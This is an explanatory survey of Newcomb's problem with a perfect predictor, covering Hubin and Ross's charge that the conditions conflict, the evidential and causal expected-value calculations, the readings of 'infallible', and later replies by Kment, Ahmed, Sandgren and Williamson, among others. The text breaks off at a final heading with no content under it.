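# Hubin and Ross on Newcomb's Perfect Predictor

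## What does it mean for Newcomb's predictor to be perfect?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. You face two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before you choose, a predictor with an excellent record has forecast what you will do. It put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to one-box and left the box empty if it expected you to two-box. You know all of this. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969.

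In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is almost certainly right. Hubin and Ross (1985), in *Newcomb's Perfect Predictor*, consider the case where it never errs. But "never errs" is ambiguous, and an argument that works on one reading can fail on another.

### The payoffs and the two calculations

Your choice and the predictor's forecast together fix what you get.

| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 (one-boxing predicted) | Closed box is empty (two-boxing predicted) |
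|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a guest piece for Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column. He suggested that the predictor might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. To close a loophole, he added that the closed box stays empty if the predictor expects you to leave the choice to a random event. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to resolve the puzzle, 89 would one-box and 37 would two-box. Most of the rest thought the story impossible or inconsistent, and five recommended some form of cheating.

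The one-boxers' reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, the view that you should choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome, counting the act as evidence. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, write the evidential value of an act A as a sum over its possible outcomes O:

EEV(A) = Σ C(O | A) × V(O)

V(O) is how much you value the outcome. C(O | A) is your credence, meaning your degree of belief between 0 and 1, that the outcome obtains given that you do A. Let value go by dollars, and let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same whichever choice you make. Then:

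- One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p.
- Two-boxing is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p).

If the predictor is right with probability p = 0.9, the expected value of one-boxing is $900,000 and that of two-boxing is $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever p is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

The accuracy need not even be the same for both choices. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, put the threshold at (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, and applied it to the average of two credences: that the predictor is right given that you one-box, and that it is right given that you two-box. Take a lazy predictor who expects one-boxing of nearly everybody, and so is right about 90% of one-boxers but only 20% of two-boxers. The average is 0.55. One-boxing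 is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $801,000, so the evidential theorist still one-boxes. (If a second thousand matters less to you than the first, r goes up a little and so does the threshold.)

Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act you expect to bring about the best outcome, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. In Spencer and Wells's notation:

CEV(A) = Σ C(A □→ O) × V(O)

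The boxed arrow stands for "if I were to do A, O would result", on a reading that leaves the past as it was. The closed box is already full or already empty, and nothing you do now will alter it. So let q be your credence that the million is there:

- One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q.
- Two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000q.

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever q is, whether you are nearly sure that the box is empty or nearly sure that it is full.

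### The dominance argument

The dominance argument supports the causal theorist's answer without using any credences. If the million is in the closed box, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing gets you $1,000 rather than nothing. Either way, you are $1,000 better off taking both boxes. Nozick pointed out to Gardner's readers that people who accept this argument think two-boxing is right even though they fully expect to get only $1,000.

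One reader, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, questioned whether the box has definite contents before you open it, comparing it to an electron that has not definitely gone through either of two slits. Nozick answered by imagining that the far side of the box is transparent and that somebody stares into it for a week before you choose, which doesn't seem to change your decision.

Both camps agree that a cruder form of the argument fails, and they agree about why. Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist in a car park who will smash your windshield unless you pay him $10. Whether you come back to a broken windshield or an intact one, you would rather have kept the $10, so by this reasoning you should refuse to pay. But if you refuse, he will break the windshield, and a new one costs $1,000. The reasoning is safe only when your act has no influence on which state obtains.

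Many of the letter writers who favoured one-boxing went further than that, holding that dominance reasoning fails whenever the act is *evidence* about the state, as it plainly is in Newcomb's problem. Nozick had considered this position and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the identity of the son's father was settled long ago. But Nozick was careful not to claim too much for the comparison, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder than the baseball case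 might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers a parallel case therefore needs to explain why the original is less clear.

Some two-boxers don't rely on dominance, even when the act has no influence on the state. Spencer and Wells imagine a "Frustrater", a reliable predictor who divides $100 between boxes A and B to thwart you. If he expects you to take one box, he puts all the money in the other. You may instead take an envelope containing $40, and if he expects that, he puts $50 in each box. The causal expected values of A and B always add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more, which is higher than the envelope's $40. But taking either box is strong evidence that it is empty, and Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope. They still two-box in Newcomb's problem, based on a different principle that ties rational choice to guidance and to the actual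 value of your options.

### Raising the accuracy to 1

Now let the predictor improve until p = 1. Evidentially, one-boxing leads by 2,000,000p − 1,001,000 dollars.

| Accuracy p | Evidential lead of one-boxing | Causal lead of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5005 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $799,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $979,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.999 | $997,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $999,000 | $1,000 |

Making the predictor perfect gives the $0 and $1,001,000 outcomes probability zero, but it doesn't change either theorist's choice. The evidential theorist already takes one box when the predictor is much less reliable, and the causal theorist still takes both. Lewis said explicitly that he would take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be".

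Some philosophers change their answer exactly when the predictor becomes perfect, even though perfection seems not to matter on these figures. Ahmed, in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), grants that it is intuitively attractive to think infallibility matters, but argues that the thought is irrational and a cognitive illusion. It is attractive because each half of the dominance argument compares two payoffs in the same column of the table, and at p = 1 there is one payoff in each column that you are sure you will not get. I think most two-boxers would agree that whether this damages the argument depends on *why* you are sure.

 

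### Four things "perfect" can mean

Suppose the predictor tosses a coin for each of ten players and, by a fluke, matches all ten choices. Its predictions are all correct in fact, but they have no connection to the choices, so an eleventh player would have no reason to expect the next one to be correct. Fischer (2001) calls a predictor "merely inerrant" if it is never actually wrong but is wrong in some possible world (some way things could have gone).

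A prediction can be correct without p being 1, because p measures your confidence and you may not know about the fluke. But if a time traveller whom you trust completely has read tomorrow's newspaper and tells you that the coin matches your choice, without telling you what you chose, then you know with certainty that the prediction is correct. This is close to the sense in which Ahmed uses "infallible", for a predictor who is certainly actually correct. The evidential calculation then gives one-boxing its full $999,000 lead, even though the prediction came from a coin. It is also natural to say that if you had chosen differently, the coin would have landed the same way and the newspaper would have reported a miss.

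A predictor that is correct whatever you do would still have been right if you had chosen differently. Fischer, replying to Erik Carlson in *Newcomb's Problem* (2001), sets out two conditionals: if you were to take only the closed box, the predictor would have put the million in it, and if you were to take both, the predictor would have left it empty. These are backtracking conditionals, which say that if you acted differently now, something earlier would have been different. Fischer's example is a man who cannot bring himself to pick up a snake because of a childhood trauma. If he were to pick one up, that would show that the trauma had never happened. It doesn't follow that he is able to pick one up, let alone that he could undo the trauma by doing so.

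*Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (Leslie 1991) describes a case closer to prediction. A traveller crossing a plain puts his hand to what looks like a giant mirror and feels flesh. He concludes that the universe is symmetric and deterministic, and that a perfect double is making every movement he makes. Suppose the double's choice determines what goes into the traveller's closed box. (Lewis argued that a "prediction" need not come before your choice, so long as your choice has no effect on it.) One might think that if the traveller were to reach for both boxes, the double would too.

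On the strongest reading, the predictor cannot be wrong. Fischer reserves the word "infallible" for a predictor of this kind, where there is no possible world in which the prediction and the choice differ. A God who could not hold a false belief would be such a predictor. If God has already predicted that you will one-box, there is no possible future continuing the actual past in which you two-box, so you cannot both have that past and be free to take either option.

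Jordan Howard Sobel, whose book *Puzzles for the Will* Fischer was reviewing, concluded that a person who knew this would have no decision to make. Suppose you are sure that one of two doors is sealed, but you don't know which. You can wonder which door you will leave by, and hope it is the one with the better prize behind it, but you can't deliberate about which to leave by. Fischer replied that *making* a choice does not require *having* one. You can still weigh the reasons for choosing each door, since you don't know which is sealed.

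Three of these four readings can be ordered by strength. A predictor that cannot be wrong would also have matched any other choice you could have made, and a predictor that is correct whatever you do is correct in fact. Neither inference holds in reverse, as the lucky coin shows. The fourth reading, certainty, concerns what you believe about the predictor, not how the prediction is connected to your act, so you could face an infallible predictor and take it for a fraud. Setting p = 1 in the evidential formula expresses only this certainty and leaves open what would have been in the closed box if you had chosen otherwise.

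## What did Hubin and Ross argue?

Hubin and Ross thought that an infallible predictor creates a difficulty that Newcomb's problem otherwise lacks. This account relies on a later paper, *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (2003), in which Maitzen and Wilson list them among the philosophers who hold that infallibility causes "a special problem of overdetermination". One way to understand the charge is that the stated conditions of the perfect version cannot all hold together.

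Philosophers call this kind of position a no-box view, which holds that the problem has no right answer because its description is defective. Nozick (1969) reported in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* that the people he tried the puzzle on split almost evenly, and that many on each side thought the other half was just being silly. The diagnosis would help to explain this, since you would expect roughly this result if each side were reasoning well from the conditions it had noticed.

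### The argument from two outcomes

A perfect predictor invites a very short argument for one-boxing. It appears as the "Fearful" answer in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), where the predictor has designed an algorithm "whose answer will match what you do". In steps:

1. The predictor makes no errors.
2. So you will either one-box and get $1,000,000 or two-box and get $1,000.
3. So if you were to one-box you would get $1,000,000, and if you were to two-box you would get $1,000.
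4. So you should one-box.

The move from step 2 to step 3 needs a defence, because step 2 is about what will happen, while step 3 is partly about an act that you will not perform. Suppose a school has awarded its bursaries on the basis of last year's family income. By coincidence, every pupil who comes by bus today has a bursary and no pupil who comes by car has one. A parent who learned this could be certain that her son will not come by bus without a bursary or by car with one. If she drives him, she would still be wrong to think that he would have a bursary if he took the bus instead.

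One could defend step 3 by saying that the predictor is correct whatever you do, which implies it directly, but you would then want a reason to believe that. The traveller in Leslie's symmetric universe thinks he has one, because he concludes that he controls his double's movements as well as his own, and so has twice the power he seemed to have. If the double's choice determines what is in the traveller's closed box, the traveller will readily accept step 3.

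An evidential theorist can skip step 3, because step 2 already tells her what to expect given each act. But she doesn't need a perfect predictor, since she also one-boxes against far less reliable ones. The people who need step 3 are those who would two-box against a predictor with 99% accuracy but one-box against a perfect one. Ahmed, in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, thinks they are under an illusion.

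### How the conditions can conflict

One can reconstruct the overspecification from three conditions, though Hubin and Ross may have set it out differently:

- (a) The prediction would be correct whatever you did.
- (b) The prediction would be the same whatever you did.
- (c) Both acts are open to you.

The argument from two outcomes uses (a). The dominance argument uses (b), because it compares your two acts while keeping the contents of the box the same. Both arguments use (c), since there is little point in advising somebody to do what he can't do.

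Suppose the predictor expected you to one-box. You are able to take both boxes, so we can ask what the predictor would have expected if you had taken both. The prediction would have been correct, by (a), so the predictor would have expected two-boxing. But the prediction would also have been the same as it actually was, by (b), so the predictor would have expected one-boxing. These two conclusions contradict each other. If the predictor actually expected two-boxing, we get the same contradiction by asking what would have happened if you had one-boxed.

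In symbols, let T be "you take both boxes" and P be "the predictor expected one-boxing". The boxed arrow again stands for "if … were so, … would be so", though how to read "if you were to two-box" is a question in its own right. Then:

- (a) gives T □→ ¬P.
- P and (b) give T □→ P.
- Together they give T □→ (P ∧ ¬P).

On the usual logic of such conditionals, the last line can be true only if T is impossible, and (c) rules that out. The contradiction requires all three conditions, so you can avoid it by giving up any one of them. The resulting advice depends on which one you give up.

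| Condition given up | What taking both would get you if the predictor actually expected one-boxing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Correct whatever you do | $1,001,000 | Two-boxing is better by $1,000 |
| (b) Same whatever you do | $1,000, because the prediction would have been different | One-boxing is better by $999,000 |
| (c) Both acts open | Nothing, because you cannot take both | There is no choice to advise on |

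The easiest way to give up (b) is to suppose that your choice affects the contents of the box, through backward causation or a trick. Nobody disputes that you should one-box in that case. McKay (2004), whom Slezak (2005) criticises in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, suggests that a sufficiently impressive predictor might lead you to suspect "some very cleverly arranged cheating". Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, models a player who assigns probability s to the being seeing his choice and then changing what is in the closed box. One-boxing gains him $1,000,000 × s on average and costs him $1,000, so he should one-box even if s is only slightly above 0.001. Even a causal theorist should agree, because if the being reacts to the choice, the choice causes the money to be there.

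Giving up (b) by appealing to a backtracking conditional is more contentious, because here your choice does not cause the prediction. Causal theorists can accept the conditional but deny that it bears on what you should do.

W. J. Talbott's *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987), which cites Hubin and Ross, describes a predictor who fits the case where (c) fails. She guarantees that her predictions come true by interfering with your decision. If she has left the closed box empty, she makes sure you take both boxes. You can't change her prediction, and you were never able to one-box. Talbott distinguishes this from a standard Newcomb problem, in which the predictor genuinely predicts, and argues that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, disagree only about the standard kind.

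### Correct in fact

We can give up (a) even if the predictor never makes a mistake. As with the lucky coin, a prediction can match what you do even though it would have been wrong if you had done otherwise. The same could be true of every player who ever faces the boxes. The predictor would then always be right, even though each player had the power to make its prediction wrong.

Weber's game shows how this could happen without luck. If s is zero, the player is certain the being cannot touch the box after he chooses, so a rational player takes both boxes. The being can work this out, so it leaves the closed box empty, and in equilibrium (when neither side would gain by changing its plan) its predictions are always right. Yet a player who departed from the plan and took only the closed box would find it empty.

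Jordan Howard Sobel's *Backward-induction arguments* (1993), which also cites Hubin and Ross, draws a similar distinction in another puzzle. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to a familiar argument, rational players who play a known number of rounds will defect in the last round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Critics reply that players who had been cooperating might not expect those later defections. Sobel thinks the critics take the assumption of rationality to cover only what the players actually do. To restore the argument, he takes it to cover what they would do in other circumstances as well.

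The same distinction limits the charge against Newcomb's problem. The three-condition argument requires a predictor that is correct whatever you do, so it doesn't apply if the predictor is merely correct in fact, or if you are merely certain that it is. A predictor that cannot be wrong also raises a problem, because once its prediction is fixed, only one act is open to you.

### Does an imperfect predictor avoid the conflict?

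Nozick originally asked readers to suppose only that the prediction was almost certainly correct. A natural reply to the charge of overspecification is therefore that it applies only to the version with a perfect predictor. If a merely reliable predictor expected you to take one box and you took both, it would have made one of its occasional mistakes.

This reply works if "reliable" describes the predictor's record, or your confidence in its prediction given what you do. It fails if "reliable" means that the prediction would *probably* have been correct whichever act you performed. Let q be your credence that the predictor expected one-boxing. If the prediction would be the same whatever you did, then:

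- Your credence that it would be correct if you one-boxed is q.
- Your credence that it would be correct if you two-boxed is 1 − q.

These add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.99, or even 0.51. Allowing a little error in (a) therefore does not make it compatible with (b). The usual version of Newcomb's problem is consistent because its accuracy figure concerns the choices people actually make. A perfect record can be consistent for the same reason.

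Wolpert and Benford (2013) also blame the description of the problem, but they don't assume a perfect predictor. They argue that the two recommendations assume different probabilistic relationships between your choice and the prediction, and that the story allows either. They conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. On their account, though, each interpretation is consistent, so the problem is ambiguous and you can repair it by saying which one you mean.

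### Too little information, or no problem at all

Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, a paper first published in 1975, belongs to the opposite branch of the no-box camp. Slezak reports that Levi blames the puzzle on the underspecification of the conditions of choice. An invented record shows how much an accuracy figure can leave out. Suppose 100,000 people have played:

| | Player one-boxed | Player two-boxed |
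|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected one-boxing | 9 | 1 |
| Predictor expected two-boxing | 9,999 | 89,991 |

The predictor is right nine times out of ten, whichever prediction it makes. But only 9 of the 10,008 one-boxers found the million, so one-boxers averaged about $899, while two-boxers averaged about $1,011. If you treat yourself as a typical player, taking both boxes is the better choice even under evidential decision theory. You therefore need to know whether "right 90% of the time" means that 90% of the predictions were correct or that 90% of the players who made each choice were predicted correctly.

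A perfect record would supply this missing information. If the predictor made no mistakes, every one-boxer found the million and no two-boxer did, whichever way you count (provided that some players made each choice). On the stronger reading, however, perfection also creates the conflict.

Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, who wrote about the problem in 1972, are harder to classify. They recommended one-boxing, and Weber and *The philosopher's paradox* count them as one-boxers. But they also gave up condition (c), because they thought the facts of the story imply that there is no free choice, though one has to behave as if there were.

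Maitzen and Wilson think that nobody understands Newcomb's problem, however reliable the predictor is. You are supposed to believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take, and they ask in which circumstances you would be taking them. If you had no belief about a forecast, you would obviously take both boxes, and the puzzle would be trivial. So the circumstances must include your belief that the predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take. But that description contains the phrase "how many boxes you will take" again, which needs the same expansion, and so on without end. They conclude that no finite description could specify the problem.

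Maitzen and Wilson argue that the regress returns even if we leave out the predictor and state only the probabilities, such as a high probability of finding the million given that you one-box. They say this probability is undefined unless you give one-boxing some chance, and a rational chooser would give it none unless she already accepted the probability.

However, a predictor can identify an event without describing what leads up to it. If the predictor forecasts what you will do at noon tomorrow, "what you will do at noon tomorrow" seems to describe the subject of the forecast completely, whatever you come to believe in the meantime. Maitzen and Wilson would probably say that this just repeats the phrase they object to. But they also accept that a similar regress makes the one-shot prisoner's dilemma incomprehensible, and many readers will find it easier to believe that the argument is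 mistaken than to accept that conclusion.

Slezak considers the problem perfectly clear but formally paradoxical. On his account, you are playing a prisoner's dilemma against yourself, with the predictor as a mirror. To work out what the predictor did, you have to work out what you will decide, which is what you are trying to settle. He cites the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who late in life stopped regarding Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem and compared it to Escher's staircase, which climbs continuously back to its starting point.

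Slezak also rejects the most ordinary explanation of the predictor's success, that an earlier state of your brain causes both the prediction and your choice. He objects that you might depart from that earlier state, and that a reliable predictor would have anticipated this. (J. L. Mackie had argued in 1977 that *any* conceivable explanation of the predictor's reliability makes the problem incoherent.) But Slezak's own predictor is right only 95% of the time, so it can miss some changes of mind, and a brain scan taken beforehand could be accurate enough. His objection is stronger against a predictor that is correct whatever you do.

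Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem against Slezak and against Maitzen and Wilson. He compares it to the toxin puzzle, in which you are offered a large sum of money for intending to drink an unpleasant but nonlethal toxin, and you receive the money before it is time to drink. You have a reason to form the intention, but once you have the money you have no reason to drink. Similarly, you might have a reason to intend to one-box before the predictor examines you, but no reason to one-box afterwards. If the predictor is imperfect, a few people could form the intention and then take both boxes, but nobody could do this if the predictor cannot be wrong.

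## If the predictor never errs, what would happen if you took both boxes?

Suppose the predictor correctly predicts that you will take only the closed box, and you find $1,000,000 in it. You might say that if you had taken both boxes, you would have gone home with $1,001,000, since the million was already there. You might also say that you would have gone home with only $1,000, since the predictor would have foreseen your choice and left the closed box empty. Accepting both answers leads to the three-condition contradiction, so each side has to explain why its answer should guide the choice.

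### Two readings of one sentence

On the standard reading, we hold the past fixed. Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out the usual account, which comes from Lewis. Of the possible worlds where you take both boxes, we consider those most like the actual world. These worlds match ours until shortly before your choice. Then a small breach of the laws of nature, which Lewis called a "miracle", makes you take the open box as well, and the laws hold again afterwards. The million is still in the closed box, so you would have got $1,001,000 and the predictor would have been wrong.

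This is compatible with a predictor that is in fact correct. Harold Noonan, in *Two-boxing is irrational*, notes that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who introduced the best-known form of causal decision theory, use "infallible" in this sense.

On the backtracking reading, we hold the predictor's success fixed and let the past vary. If you had taken both boxes, the predictor would have expected it and left the closed box empty, so you would have got $1,000. We do sometimes talk this way. In Noonan's example, a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep and got up at eight can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Lewis accepted such readings in special contexts but thought we normally return to the standard one.

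### Gibbard and Harper's case for two-boxing

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. They use the causal formula given earlier and read its conditionals in the standard way.

If you are certain that the predictor is right, your credence that the million is there equals your credence that you will one-box. The formula then gives these values:

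| Credence that you will one-box | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

As you become more confident that you will take both boxes, you become less confident that the million is there, but taking both is still worth $1,000 more than taking one. Gibbard and Harper therefore think their argument holds unchanged when the predictor is infallible. They accept that one-boxers will leave richer. In their view, a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich.

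They support this with a version in which you look inside the closed box before deciding whether to take the thousand. If you can see the million, there seems to be no reason to leave the thousand behind. Christopher Viger, Carl Hoefer and Daniel Viger, in *The philosopher's paradox*, reply that looking first changes the game, because a player can now defy the prediction. If she takes both boxes when she sees the million and only the closed box when she sees that it is empty, no prediction about her could be right. But a player determined to take both boxes will do so whatever she sees, and the predictor can predict her correctly by leaving the closed box empty.

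Whether Gibbard and Harper's formula favours two-boxing depends on how you read its conditionals. On the backtracking reading, you are certain that one-boxing would get you $1,000,000 and that two-boxing would get you $1,000, so the formula favours one-boxing. Dorst argues that anyone attracted to their approach must either accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory than it looks, or stop explaining causal decision theory in terms of such conditionals.

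### Horgan and the predictor's success

Terence Horgan defended the backtracking reading in 1981. He gave the predictor's correctness more weight than an exact match with the past when deciding which possible worlds are most like ours. Viger, Hoefer and Viger credit him with anticipating a dilemma for Lewis. If the small miracle changes the prediction, the closed box is empty. If it doesn't, the predictor is wrong, which contradicts what we were told about its success.

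A causal theorist can accept that the predictor would have been wrong if you had chosen differently, because it is still correct about the choice you actually make. Horgan's dilemma is a problem for her only if the predictor would be correct whatever you did, and she has no reason to grant that.

She can also give a reason for holding the contents of the box fixed. Kment adapts an example from Dorothy Edgington in which you decline to buy lottery ticket 17 and then watch 17 win a chancy draw. If you had bought the ticket, you would have won. But if the company had used a different, identical machine, 17 might not have come up. We hold the result fixed when we imagine you buying the ticket, but not when we imagine a different machine, because the machine helped cause the result and your decision about the ticket didn't. Your choice between the boxes likewise doesn't cause their contents, so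 we can hold the contents fixed when we imagine you choosing differently.

Jordan Howard Sobel built this restriction into his own theory. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Sobel's special conditional "if A, then B" is true if and only if either B is already the case and would remain so if A were the case, or A would cause B. When the million is in the box, "if I took both, the closed box would be empty" meets neither condition.

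Fischer argues instead that a two-boxer can grant the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, calls the argument ingenious but thinks it fails.

### Psychological coherence

Viger, Hoefer and Viger give a reason why some backtracking conditionals might be true. They set aside predictors that succeed by luck, against whom they would take both boxes. If the success isn't luck, the predictor must be responding to something in you that also leads to your choice. A rational choice has to fit the rest of your beliefs and desires. So if you, a committed one-boxer, had rationally taken both boxes, your psychology would have been different beforehand, and the predictor would have noticed. Lewis's miracle would instead turn you into a two-boxer at the last instant, contrary to your psychological history.

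Hubin and Ross compare the choice to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect the shot. Yet a golfer with a sore shoulder who plans to stop swinging at impact will hit bad shots, because the swing is one continuous movement.

The causal theorist can agree that your psychology causes both the prediction and the choice, and reply that a common cause is no more a reason to one-box than it was to choose baseball in Nozick's example. The golfer's plan to stop affects the shot because she forms the plan before she hits the ball. If she finds that she can stop once the ball is in the air, she should stop and spare her shoulder. A late change of mind can also be coherent, since a lifelong one-boxer might think through the dominance argument for the first time.

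Viger, Hoefer and Viger allow one exception. If you fall ill and a friend whom the predictor never assessed takes your place, she should take both boxes. The causal theorist will ask why their advice to you should differ from their advice to her when the same money is in the same boxes. They answer that your choice, unlike hers, is tied to the prediction. Both sides accept that tie but disagree about whether it should count as a reason.

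### Noonan's objection

Noonan grants Gibbard and Harper their reading of the conditionals but objects to what they do with them. A two-boxer expects to get $1,000, and he expects that he will get $1,000,000 if he one-boxes. So his aim can't be to get as much money as possible, only to get more than he *would* get if he were to one-box.

According to Noonan, an aim of this kind justifies an act only if, together with your beliefs, it produces another aim that you can state without "would". He imagines a businessman who wants to do better than his rival would have done in his place. The businessman can make $900,000 easily, $2 million with honest effort or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes the rival would have made $1 million. This gives him the aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy $900,000.

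Someone who has decided to two-box believes that the closed box is empty, so he believes that he would get nothing if he were to one-box. This gives him the aim of getting more than nothing. But he can't deny that he will get more than nothing if he one-boxes, because all his evidence about that case points to the million. So the aim gives him no reason to prefer two boxes. A one-boxer, by contrast, can say that he is trying to get a million.

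A causal theorist could reply that two-boxing does have a plain aim, which is to take the visible thousand as well as whatever is in the closed box. Noonan would answer that the player cares only about his total and expects it to be larger if he one-boxes. But that expectation treats the act as evidence of what is in the box, which the causal theorist thinks is the wrong way to compare the acts. She will reject Noonan's principle for the same reason.

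### When the past and the laws guarantee the prediction

So far the causal theorist could say that the predictor would have been wrong. This is harder to say in a case Kment calls Pre-Determined Newcomb. In that case, you are certain that facts you can't influence, including past events and laws of nature, guarantee that the prediction is correct and that the predictor has filled the box accordingly. Under the causal formula, the $1,001,000 outcome still counts in favour of two-boxing, even though you are certain that nobody can get it without breaking a law of nature.

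*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) lists Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988) among the replies to Teddy Seidenfeld, who argued in 1984 that causal decision theory can advise us to bet on the impossible if our choices may be predetermined. Seidenfeld's challenge involves infallibility in the strong sense, where the past and the laws leave no room for error. Sobel was aware that this differs from a record without errors. Fischer had credited Nozick with suggesting that the two call for different answers, but later acknowledged Sobel's point that Nozick had never discussed how they are related.

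Arif Ahmed sharpened the challenge with a bet on the past. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that you will keep your arm down. You are certain that determinism is true and that you can't affect P. In Kment's version, the payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

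Let q be your credence in P. On the causal formula, with the conditionals read in the standard way:

- Raising your arm is worth 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1.
- Keeping it down is worth q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10.

Raising your arm is better by $9 whatever q is. But if you raise it, P is false and you lose $1, whereas if you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. The whole $9 advantage comes from a $10 win and a $10 loss that you are certain will not happen.

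Ahmed and Kment think you should keep your arm down. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz's intuition is that you should raise it, so he doesn't consider the case a serious problem for causal decision theory. He is more worried by Ahmed's bet on the laws, in which you want to say something true and must either affirm or deny a deterministic theory for which you have strong evidence. Suppose the theory is true and you are going to affirm it. On the standard reading, if you had denied it, a miracle would have occurred, the theory would have been false, and your denial would have been true. Causal decision theory therefore permits you to deny the theory no matter how confident you are that it's true.

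### Repairing causal decision theory

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose that you ignore any outcome you are certain would involve breaking a law of nature. You then rescale your credences in the remaining possibilities and apply the causal formula as before. In the arm bet, you are then certain to lose $1 if you raise your arm and certain to gain $1 if you keep it down.

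In the usual Newcomb problem you don't know which outcomes would break a law, even if you believe in determinism, so you still take both boxes. In Pre-Determined Newcomb the rule seems to exclude the $0 and $1,001,000 outcomes, leaving $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Sandgren and Williamson had hoped to recommend two-boxing in every version, but Solomon doubts that they can in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*. Sandgren and Williamson don't say whether you should also ignore outcomes that an oracle or a time traveller has ruled out. A perfect predictor whose success doesn't follow from known laws might be a similar case.

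For the bet on the laws, Williamson and Sandgren suggest holding both the past and the laws fixed when we ask what would have happened. If determinism is true, no possible world has the same past and laws but a different choice, so they bring in impossible worlds that contain one small, local impossibility. They also offer a version that avoids impossible worlds by making the bet about the laws of the *actual* world. You would then affirm the theory you believe. But this change alone doesn't help the one-boxer, because if the past stays fixed, the million stays in the box, and two-boxing would still have brought $1,001,000, though now in an impossible world. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* also develops an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different.

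Kment changes the theory more deeply. He thinks you should hold fixed every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect, and assess each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. On his view, you should follow evidential decision theory if you are certain that such facts determine your choice, and causal decision theory if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, you take a weighted average of the values that the two theories assign to each option.

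On this view, whether the past determines your choice matters more than whether the predictor is perfect. If you are certain that nothing outside your influence determines your choice, you should two-box, even if you are also certain that the predictor is right. If you are certain that something outside your influence does determine it, you should one-box, even if the predictor is only 99% accurate.

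Even a slight suspicion of determinism can be enough to favor one-boxing. Suppose you are certain that the prediction is correct, and you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, whether or not the past determines your choice. If you give determinism a 1% chance of being true, Kment's formula makes one-boxing worth about $502,500 and two-boxing about $498,500. The two are equal when that chance is roughly 0.2%.

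Kment admits that the verdict can change abruptly. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, the million is as likely to be there as not, and you are certain that the past gives one of your options a chance of 0.9999 but doesn't determine your choice. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If you become certain that the past does determine your choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that your evidence has changed abruptly too. Once you are certain that the past permits only one act, the supposition that it permits one-boxing is strong evidence about the prediction.

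James Joyce defends the causal answer to a variant of the arm bet. If the past and the laws permit only one act, he says, you have no real choice, so you should compare your options only on the assumption that determinism is false. This is close to giving up the condition that both acts are open. Kment objects with another bet. You are nearly certain that determinism is true, and betting on it wins $1,000,000 if you are right and costs nothing if you are wrong. Betting against it wins $1 if you are right and costs $1,000,000 if you are wrong. Joyce's reasoning seems to imply that you should bet against determinism.

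### Can a two-boxer bet sensibly on the laws?

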